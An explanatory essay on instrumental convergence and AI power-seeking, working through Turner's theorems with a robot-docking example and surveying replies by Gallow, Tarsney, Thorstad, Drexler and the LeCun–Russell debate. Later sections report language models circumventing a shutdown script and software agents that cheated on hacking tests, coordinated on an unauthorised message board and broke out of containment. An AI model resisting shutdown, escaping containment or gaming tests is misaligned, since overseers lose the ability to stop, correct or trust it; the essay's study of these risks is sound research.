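Experiments with language models show only what particular models do with particular prompts, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most possible goals. Nobody can build and test a robot for each of those goals, so some researchers have tried to prove the claim mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

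### What the theorem says

The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. The agent's action in each state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function lists the rewards for all the states and represents the agent's goal. The theorem concerns optimal agents, which always act to get the most reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor g, between 0 and 1, so a low g works much like a short planning horizon.

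Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate parts of its world. If the futures open to it after the first action include a copy of those after the second, with only the names of the states changed, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

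One version of the result holds for any discount factor but needs an exact copy, including the timing. A second version doesn't need the copy and compares only the states where the agent could end up permanently. This version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which in effect means g = 1. Turner and colleagues use it to argue that such agents tend to avoid being switched off, because a switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent could end up in many different states.

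### A robot that can dock or run flat

A robot low on charge can either work until its battery is flat, which is one final outcome, or dock and then reach any of three others, such as a clean kitchen, a clean hall or a finished patrol. The reward for each of the four outcomes is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Docking itself earns nothing and delays the reward by one step.

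Let X be the reward for running flat and M the largest of the other three rewards. Docking is optimal when gM is greater than X. Since X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below gM is gM itself. Averaged over all the values M could take, the probability is:

P(docking is optimal) = g × (average value of M)

The chance that all three rewards are below some number m is m³, so M has a probability density of 3m². Its average is the integral of m × 3m² from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. Docking is therefore optimal with probability g × 3/4. With n outcomes after docking instead of three, the same steps give:

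P(docking is optimal) = g × n/(n + 1)

| Outcomes after docking | g = 1 | g = 0.9 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 81% | 45% |

With three outcomes, docking is the better bet only if g is above 2/3. If g is below 1/2, adding outcomes cannot make docking more likely than not.

The theorem covers only the patient robot, with g = 1. Suppose the four rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. There are 24 ways to assign them, and running flat gets the 0.9 in six of these, so docking is best in the other 18, or 75%. With g = 0.5, docking is best only in the six assignments where running flat gets the 0.3. The theorem doesn't apply here because the delay at the dock means that the futures after docking no longer contain an exact copy of running flat. If running flat also took an extra step, the delays would cancel and docking would be best in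 75% of the assignments for any g above zero.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. By their formula, the dock has a power of 3/4 and the flat battery 1/2, whatever the value of g. An impatient robot that docks is therefore seeking power, even though docking is the wrong choice for most of its possible goals. In the paper's own example of this, reaching the more powerful state requires a detour. That state has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the alternative, but going there is optimal only a third of the time.

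### Four changes, and the bounds that match them

The 75% figure depends on several assumptions about the robot that engineers routinely violate. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for a patient robot.

| Change | Result | Matching bound |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action | Never docks, or always docks | Limited action set, or a hard constraint on energy |
| End the task before the battery matters | Docking gains nothing | Charging only enough for the job |
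| Accept any outcome that is good enough | Docks less often, if it carries on by default | A default of doing nothing more |
| Add another robot's charger | A third of reward functions favour occupying it | A fleet manager that assigns chargers |

If an engineer removes docking from the action set, the robot can't dock, even though docking would still score higher under three quarters of the possible reward functions. A control barrier function rules out commands that would let the battery run flat, so the robot docks whatever its reward function is, including the quarter of cases in which running flat would score higher.

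The same argument applies to a stop button. Being switched off is one final outcome, just like a flat battery, so if the robot could block the button and reach three other outcomes, blocking it would earn more reward under 75% of reward functions. Turner and colleagues write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Engineers try to prevent this physically with an emergency stop that cuts the motor power.

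Suppose the job ends while the battery still has charge. The robot can reach all the same outcomes without docking, so docking only delays them. At g = 1 the two choices tie, and at any lower g docking is never better. Roombas that charge just enough to finish cleaning have this kind of bound on the size of each charge. The bound is weaker for a robot with a standing order to clean every day, because there is always another job for which more charge would help.

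An engineer could also shorten the planning horizon, but a robot that ignored everything beyond its next step would never dock. Notomista and Egerstedt's short-sighted controller still gets the robot to dock because its energy constraint substitutes for planning ahead.

The effect of accepting a good-enough outcome depends on what the robot does by default. Suppose a patient robot keeps working if running flat would earn at least t, and otherwise picks the best outcome. It docks when X is below t and M is above X. For a given value x of X, the chance that M is higher is 1 − x³, and adding this up from x = 0 to x = t gives:

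P(dock) = t − t⁴/4

A robot that accepts any outcome worth at least t = 0.2 docks 20% of the time. Raising t to 0.5 increases this to 48%. At t = 1 no outcome is good enough, and the robot again docks 75% of the time.

But if the robot picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough, or takes the best if none is, it treats all four outcomes alike and docks 75% of the time whatever the threshold. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In one example, an agent chooses between one item and a group of two, and the three items are worth 10, 5 and 0. If it picks at random among those worth at least 3, it takes one from the group two thirds of the time, averaged over the six ways of assigning the values. An agent that always took the best item would do so just as often. So modest aims limit resource-seeking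 only if the robot also prefers to leave things as they are, like the robots that Notomista and Egerstedt programmed to do nothing unless a constraint required it.

The last change adds a second charger, which another robot needs. Occupying it would provide enough energy for two longer jobs. There are now six outcomes, each equally likely to be the best, and two require the second charger. A third of reward functions therefore favour occupying it, although none of them assigns value to harming the other robot.

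An engineer could subtract a penalty c from the reward for occupying the charger. The chance that a patient robot takes it anyway is:

P(occupy) = 2 × [(1 − c)⁶/6 + c(1 − c)⁵/5]

A penalty of 0.2 cuts the figure from 33% to 11%, and a penalty of 0.5 cuts it to about 1%. The figure reaches zero only when the penalty is as large as the largest possible reward. A fleet manager that assigns each robot a charger cuts it to zero at once, if the robot cannot ignore the assignment.

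Even a patient robot gains by using the other charger when its own has a queue and the other is free, because both lead to the same three jobs but the free one gets it there sooner. An impatient robot is less likely to charge at all, but when it does, it also gains by using the free charger.

### How strong the tendency is

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts the logic of the docking example but thinks little follows from it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. The choice between running flat and docking for just one job is one of these, so the first row of the table starts at 50%.

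When choices follow one another, Gallow does find a bias. In a game called "Take or Wait?", Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. Sia will probably wait, because to stop now Sia would have to prefer today's prize to all the later ones, just as the robot would have to prefer a flat battery to all three jobs. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

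A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, Sia is playing Russian roulette. The safe option ends the game, while surviving a shot brings another choice, so Sia's bias towards more choices means it will probably pull the trigger.

Suppose the robot faces a similar choice between a safe dock that leads to one outcome and a risky corridor that has a one-in-six chance of leaving it with a flat battery and otherwise leads to three outcomes. For a patient robot with a random goal, the corridor is the better choice with probability 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 3/4, or about 71%.

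Gallow adds that the drawbacks of pursuing a useful resource can outweigh its benefits. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery. In the docking example, the factor g represents these drawbacks, and at g = 0.5 they outweigh the benefits for most goals.

Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Tarsney is right if the agent has only two options. If it has hundreds, Gallow's even odds apply to each pair of options, and the chance that the agent picks any particular one could be small.

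### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney was answering Gallow and an earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney wanted to preserve what is true in the convergence claim without relying on Turner's assumptions about rewards that add up over time. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns odds to the possible final outcomes.

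An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a state that allows everything another state does and something more. Suppose a docked robot could still end up in exactly the same state as a robot with a flat battery by standing still. A patient robot would then lose nothing by docking. It would gain in 75% of cases and be indifferent in the rest, so if it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would dock in 87.5% of cases. Tarsney makes a similar argument for survival in general, because a living agent can usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing.

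If a position expands an agent's options in every direction, almost every agent will choose it, whatever its goals. Tarsney suggests that energy, money and computing power might expand options this way, since they can help with any aim, but admits that this is an idealisation. For instance, a robot vacuum gains nothing from charge it won't use.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle every such choice. Suppose a robot is choosing between two chargers and four outcomes are possible. The first charger lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three at a sixth each.

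| What the robot wants | Chance of success with the first charger | Chance of success with the second charger |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Without knowing which kind of goal the robot has, nobody can say which charger gives it more power or which it will choose.

Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or trying to get it meant giving up a great deal. Convergence predicts much less where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. By this test, it predicts much less about warehouse robots, since none of them could get control of much more than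 a charger.

An agent that seeks power does not always take it from others. If a group of friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice, all of them have complete power over the toppings. Similarly, when every robot has its own charger, one robot can charge without keeping another from charging. When 100 robots share 15 chargers, a robot that takes one can make another wait.

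### From useful goals to catastrophic ones

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also separates what is useful to agents from what they would pursue. Thorstad distinguishes both from "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue some things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs this claim, the strongest of the three, and that the leading arguments don't establish it.

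Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Even a modest weight can have a large effect. A penalty of 0.2 for occupying a charger cut such cases by two thirds, to 11%, though that may still be too many if the harm is grave enough.

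Thorstad also objects that Turner's theorem addresses the wrong step in the argument. The theorem concerns agents that avoid being switched off, while the alarming claim is that they would gather resources at humanity's expense, which Turner and colleagues offer only as a conjecture. The docking example has the same gap. It gives a patient robot a 75% chance of seeking a charge, but the chance of it seeking somebody else's charger was zero until the example included such a charger and a job that required it.

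Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, people could protect themselves by building a Dreamland. If agents would not go because all those states are much the same to them, the number of states is little help in predicting what they will do.

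The docking figures are just as easy to change. Suppose the robot can choose among nine places to run flat, and each counts as a separate outcome with its own random reward. Only three of the 12 outcomes then require docking, so the figure for a patient robot falls from 75% to 25%. If instead there is one place to run flat, but the three jobs are so similar that they always have the same reward, the jobs count as one outcome and the figure is 50%.

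An owner would care a good deal about having a clean kitchen and hardly at all about where the robot runs out of battery. This is a good reason to prefer the original count, but it depends on knowing what the robot is for.

### Why designed and trained goals are not random draws

Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others, and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In a footnote to one version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, they add that reward functions only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals.

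Thorstad illustrates the point with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, this person would be a robber. But upbringing, like training, doesn't assign values by shuffling them, so the swap doesn't show that the person came close to being a robber, or that adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes makes a criminal life more likely.

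Krakovna and Kramar try to meet this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and consider all the reward functions that fit the rewards it received there. Many of these functions differ in situations that training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent whose goal is drawn at random from this smaller set will still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

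Suppose training has fixed the reward for running flat at 0.9, as it might for a rescue robot that should keep working until its battery is empty, but has never covered the three jobs that docking makes available. A patient robot docks if at least one of those jobs has a random reward above 0.9. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, down from 75% before training. But if docking leads to ten unfamiliar outcomes instead of three, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A robot deployed where docking leads to many more outcomes than it did in training could therefore regain much of the tendency to dock that training had removed.

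This calculation still treats the unfamiliar rewards as random. A robot that had learned to care about rescues might place little value on any other job, and would then carry on until its battery ran out, no matter how many other jobs were available. The disagreement is therefore largely about how learned goals extend to new situations, which mathematics alone can't settle.

The evidence on that is mixed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, treating what had been a means as an end. He expects models trained on a broad range of human knowledge to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He reports that GPT-4o, when told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what a model will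 do when it can act, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot tests showed.

Random rewards can give estimates that are too high or too low for robots with designed goals. They make a flat battery as likely as a clean kitchen to be the best outcome, which is not true of any commercial vacuum cleaner. For most household jobs, the share of goals that favour docking must be close to 100%, so 75% is too low. The one-in-three figure for occupying another robot's charger could be too high or too low, depending on whether the engineers penalised delaying the other robot.

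## Whether bounded robots count for or against the worry

Nearly every robot described so far takes the energy it needs and then goes back to work. The worry is that general agents with almost any goal would seek resources without limit, or against their operators' wishes. Millions of well-behaved robots are strong evidence against this only if they would be much more likely to exist if the worry were false than if it were true.

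### A likelihood test

Suppose that well-bounded robots would be 99% likely if the worry were false and 95% likely if it were true. (All the probabilities in this test are invented.) Someone who starts out thinking the worry is 50% likely to be correct should then update as follows:

P(worry true, given bounded robots) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 49%

The two likelihoods are close because a robot vacuum would stay within its bounds whichever side was right. It can't work out what extra energy would be good for. The 95% allows for the chance that a strong tendency would already have appeared in small ways, perhaps in robots that learn when to charge.

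Adding more robots hardly changes the probability, because they all stay within bounds for much the same reason, which is that their action sets are small. After seeing one model, a person who believed in convergence would expect the other 99 to behave the same way. If the 100 models were instead independent tests with these same likelihoods, the probability would fall from 50% to below 2%.

An observation counts for more when the two sides expect different things.

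| Observation | Likelihood if the worry is false | Likelihood if it is true | Probability of the worry, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed robots stay within their bounds | 99% | 95% | 49% |
| A general planner with access to extra energy takes only what its job needs | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| A general planner blocks its off switch, though nobody told it to protect itself | 5% | 50% | 91% |

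The second observation is informative only if the planner can model what it could do with extra energy, has a job long enough to use that energy, and has no stopping rule. None of the commercial robots in the earlier sections clearly meets all three conditions.

### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's brakes

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence alone does not produce that drive "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook.

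The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In an article for Scientific American, Russell described self-preservation in a machine as a logical consequence of having a purpose it can't achieve once it stops working.

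Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. If pressing reduces the reward by c, the robot presses only when p is greater than c.

Much of the exchange was in effect about c, the chance that pressing the button gets the robot stopped. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. If the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off when it leaves the person alone, and a 5% chance of being stopped when it presses the button, it does better to leave the person alone. This protection weakens as the robot becomes harder to stop. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly finds that the classic arguments rely heavily on AI systems being able to take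 over easily.

LeCun expected designers to set c themselves, by putting safeguards in the objective. He compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as ordinary engineering, in which people notice a bad effect and correct it. He said they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something very powerful with a bad objective that nobody could change.

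Russell is right about the mathematics, and the robots in this report support LeCun's view of what engineers normally do. Neither point settles whether engineers would get every important safeguard right on a machine that was hard to correct afterwards.

LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. A Roomba that charges just enough to finish the job has the same kind of bound. But the bound doesn't limit self-preservation before delivery, and a standing order for coffee every morning would weaken it.

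He also said that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous, since developers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. That point has dated, because the language models that have since controlled robots choose many of their own steps. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, wrote in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* that he didn't think people had significantly changed their minds.

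### Useful machines with bounded jobs

LeCun's case depends on designers adding safeguards to a machine with an open-ended goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that most useful work doesn't need one.

Drexler starts from Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, people can give even a superintelligent system a small, short-term goal. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Gathering resources or planning for its own survival would only waste time, and developers who optimise for speed and cost would tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler expects people to divide large projects, including building better AI, into many tasks of this kind.

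Drexler observes that self-driving cars generally avoid destroying themselves, though missiles don't. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, and says they emerge from "local functional incentives". A car that avoids a wall does what its buyers want, and needs no plan for its own future.

Warehouse fleets fit this description well. One program bids for a delivery, another assigns a charger, and a third orders maintenance when a robot has done a set amount of work. These fleets have run commercially for years, which is good evidence that bounded systems can do valuable work over long periods, but much weaker evidence that people will build only bounded systems. A customer may prefer one general assistant to a dozen separate services, and Drexler himself warns about a learning system that has internet access and aims to maximise the money in certain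 accounts.

In his recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that analyses of instrumental convergence are "often correct given their conditions". Systems that persistently pursued unbounded goals would favour preserving themselves and acquiring resources. He argues that these conditions result from how people design systems and divide up tasks, and that high capability doesn't require them. His disagreement with Russell is therefore largely about what people will choose to build.

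Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues from existing machines, pointing out that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate. Human self-preservation comes from natural selection, and the essay predicts that machines will develop the same drive only if people let them evolve in a similar way.

The chess engine is about as uninformative as the vacuum by the likelihood test. Its only actions are chess moves, so it couldn't resist even if resisting would help it win. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) explains that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. The piece uses this to object to Omohundro's chess robot, and it is a good objection to anyone who expects an ordinary chess program to break out. But it also means that we can't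 learn from chess programs how an agent with a much larger search space would behave.

### The chess robot, and a need that all robots share

Unlike a chess engine, Omohundro's robot can act in the world. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain to friends why such a robot should try to stay switched on. The robot's goal has no natural end, so LeCun's point about the delivered coffee doesn't apply.

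A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives conditions under which this reasoning holds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains it with an agent that can leave its off button alone, make a press less likely, or try to press the button. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

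One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Human Progress suggests a rule that would break this assumption by setting the agent's reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. In the coffee example, this would raise c to 1, so the robot would never gain by pressing. The rule would have to cover every form of resistance, including persuading people not to reach for the button, and training would have to make the agent follow it.

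Thorstad's earlier point that agents weigh several goals at once applies to shutdown too. An agent that usually avoids being switched off might accept shutdown if continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also frustrate many goals.

Working robots provide some evidence for convergence. Vacuum cleaners, security robots, delivery drones and factory humanoids do very different jobs, but they all need energy, and nearly all of their designers gave them a way to get it. If we treat each designer and robot as a single agent, agents with very different goals have repeatedly adopted the same means. This is strong evidence that energy is useful for most goals. LeCun and Drexler don't dispute that, and it does little to show that an agent would seek energy without limit.

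### Did engineers have to restrain a drive?

Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Someone who shares the worry could argue that robots don't hoard energy because engineers counteracted the drive, and that the bounds in the earlier sections prove it. If that were right, many of those bounds should restrain robots from seeking energy.

| Rule | What can happen without it | Effect |
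|---|---|---|
| Return threshold and reserve | The robot runs flat at work | Seeks energy sooner |
| Resume level | The robot leaves the dock too early | Takes more energy |
| Check for current at the dock | The robot sits on the dock without charging | Tries again |
| Open-RMF's emergency charging | Robots run too low to get back | Seeks energy sooner |
| Open-RMF's later fix for withdrawn robots | A robot under repair drives to its charger | Held back |
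| Queue for shared chargers | Two robots choose the same charger | Held back until its turn |

Most of the rules make robots seek *enough* energy. The clearest restraint, the fix for withdrawn robots, corrected a problem that an earlier rule had caused. The robotaxis whose batteries ran flat on July 4 needed a rule to secure them more energy. Without such rules, a typical robot would work until its battery was empty, so it is hard to say that engineers were restraining a drive for energy.

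A good reply to this is that these robots can't plan far enough ahead to work out that charging helps with their work, so engineers had to set a battery threshold for returning to the charger. A planner that looked a day ahead could work out the need to charge from the task alone. Engineers could then delete the return threshold, and the rules they still had to write would mostly be upper limits.

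Researchers could test this reply by examining the code of future robots. If it is correct, engineers who adopt better planners will write fewer rules that make robots charge and more that stop them from taking too many resources. If drives instead have to be built in, upper limits should remain rare, apart from those that protect the battery or share out chargers.

The farm robot that Lima and colleagues tested is an early and ambiguous case. The language model chose how far to charge the robot, but the robot had only one dock and one battery, so it could not hoard much.

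### Bounds on a planner that chooses its own means

Some bounds, such as emergency stops and control barrier functions, work no matter how capable the planner is. This is the best reason to expect today's methods to carry over to more capable robots.

The objection is that a planner may find a way around the bound. *Fetch the Coffee*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two machines. The "Javan Roomba" is built only to fetch coffee, and its engineers leave only one or two questions to training, such as how close to the person is close enough. The "Promethean Servant" has no built-in knowledge of coffee and must work out what the request means. The Roomba might spill hot coffee on someone's ankle, but people can check everything it can do. One participant notes that the Roomba would become a risk if its makers gave it more and more freedom to choose actions they couldn't fully evaluate.

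One participant argues that a servant able to understand the request would also understand that it doesn't include turning the building into a coffee pot. Another replies that the servant could understand this and still do harm, because its real objective would be its makers' imperfect definition of satisfying requests. Robots with a single job can't settle this disagreement, since nobody relies on their understanding.

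A rough calculation shows why freedom of action matters. Suppose a planner has n possible routes to something it shouldn't take, and engineers miss each route with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route stays open is:

P(open) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% for ten routes, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. Instead of blocking every route, engineers can allow only a short list of actions. But one very general action, such as running any code or sending any message, can reopen hundreds of routes. The robot in Butter-Bench had such a messaging tool.

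An off switch remains reliable however large n becomes, as long as none of the routes leads to the switch. Thorstad describes an experiment in which one of the routes did lead there. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, they told the models that the next request would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further questions in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

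Thorstad considers this weak evidence for a catastrophic shutdown problem. It involved a single task with no serious harm at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their assigned task, without any wider goal of survival.

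The more useful result for an engineer is that the models could access the shutdown script meant to stop them. A switch on a separate circuit would have worked regardless of their motives. Robots are reassuring because engineers know how to build such switches, but cutting power to one computer may not stop software that can copy itself to another.

In January 2026, *Institutional AI* cited a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in AI systems, probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. An incident that researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated in August comes closer. During OpenAI's tests of hacking ability, more than 1,200 software agents received tasks that, by mistake, could not be solved legitimately. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of containment. Ajeya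 Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, partly because it might be generally useful.

We can learn much more about general agents from this incident than from the vacuums, because the agents involved could choose their own means and their tasks didn't include gathering resources. The incident also shows that resource-seeking and self-protection, which people often conflate, can occur separately. Some agents sacrificed their own environments to pass information to others, so the group sought resources while some of its members gave up protecting themselves.

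### Companies that compete for chargers

Waymo competed with private drivers for chargers in San Diego and went to court to keep charging at night in Santa Monica, though its cars don't hoard electricity themselves. The company wanted the chargers only to provide rides. One could therefore argue that instrumental convergence has already happened in the company rather than in its robots, and that bounds inside each car can't prevent it.

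Russell made a broader version of the argument in the 2019 exchange, describing the corporation as a machine for maximising a fixed objective, profit. He said that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity, yet they anticipated global warming decades ago and outwitted everyone else to keep selling fuel. LeCun agreed that companies can be "super-human" and have the wrong objectives, but replied that societies have long corrected them with laws. He said the occasional failures of those laws are a more immediate threat than AI.

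The Waymo case is weak evidence of convergence. The claim is about agents with very different final goals, but robotaxi companies all want to make money selling rides, so naturally they want the same chargers. People at Waymo also chose to expand, whereas the worry is about machines that seek resources without anyone intending it. Both sides of the debate would have expected a growing taxi company to look for places to charge, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

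Drexler goes further and observes that the global economy already pursues every goal on Bostrom's list, including resources and better technology. He thinks that reading a single will into this would be like attributing one to an ecosystem. Even so, a queue of twenty robotaxis delays the driver behind it just as much without such a will. Convergence is a claim about behaviour, so it could apply to companies even if they don't have minds. But they would have to acquire resources because those resources serve many different goals, and the competition for chargers in San Diego doesn't show that.

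A better test would compare organisations that run similar electric fleets for different purposes, such as a taxi company, a city bus service and a charity that delivers meals. Researchers could count the charging sites each one holds beyond what its vehicles need, and assess how hard it fights to keep them. If all three held far more than they needed, this would support convergence among organisations. If only the taxi company did, its plans for growth would be the more likely explanation.
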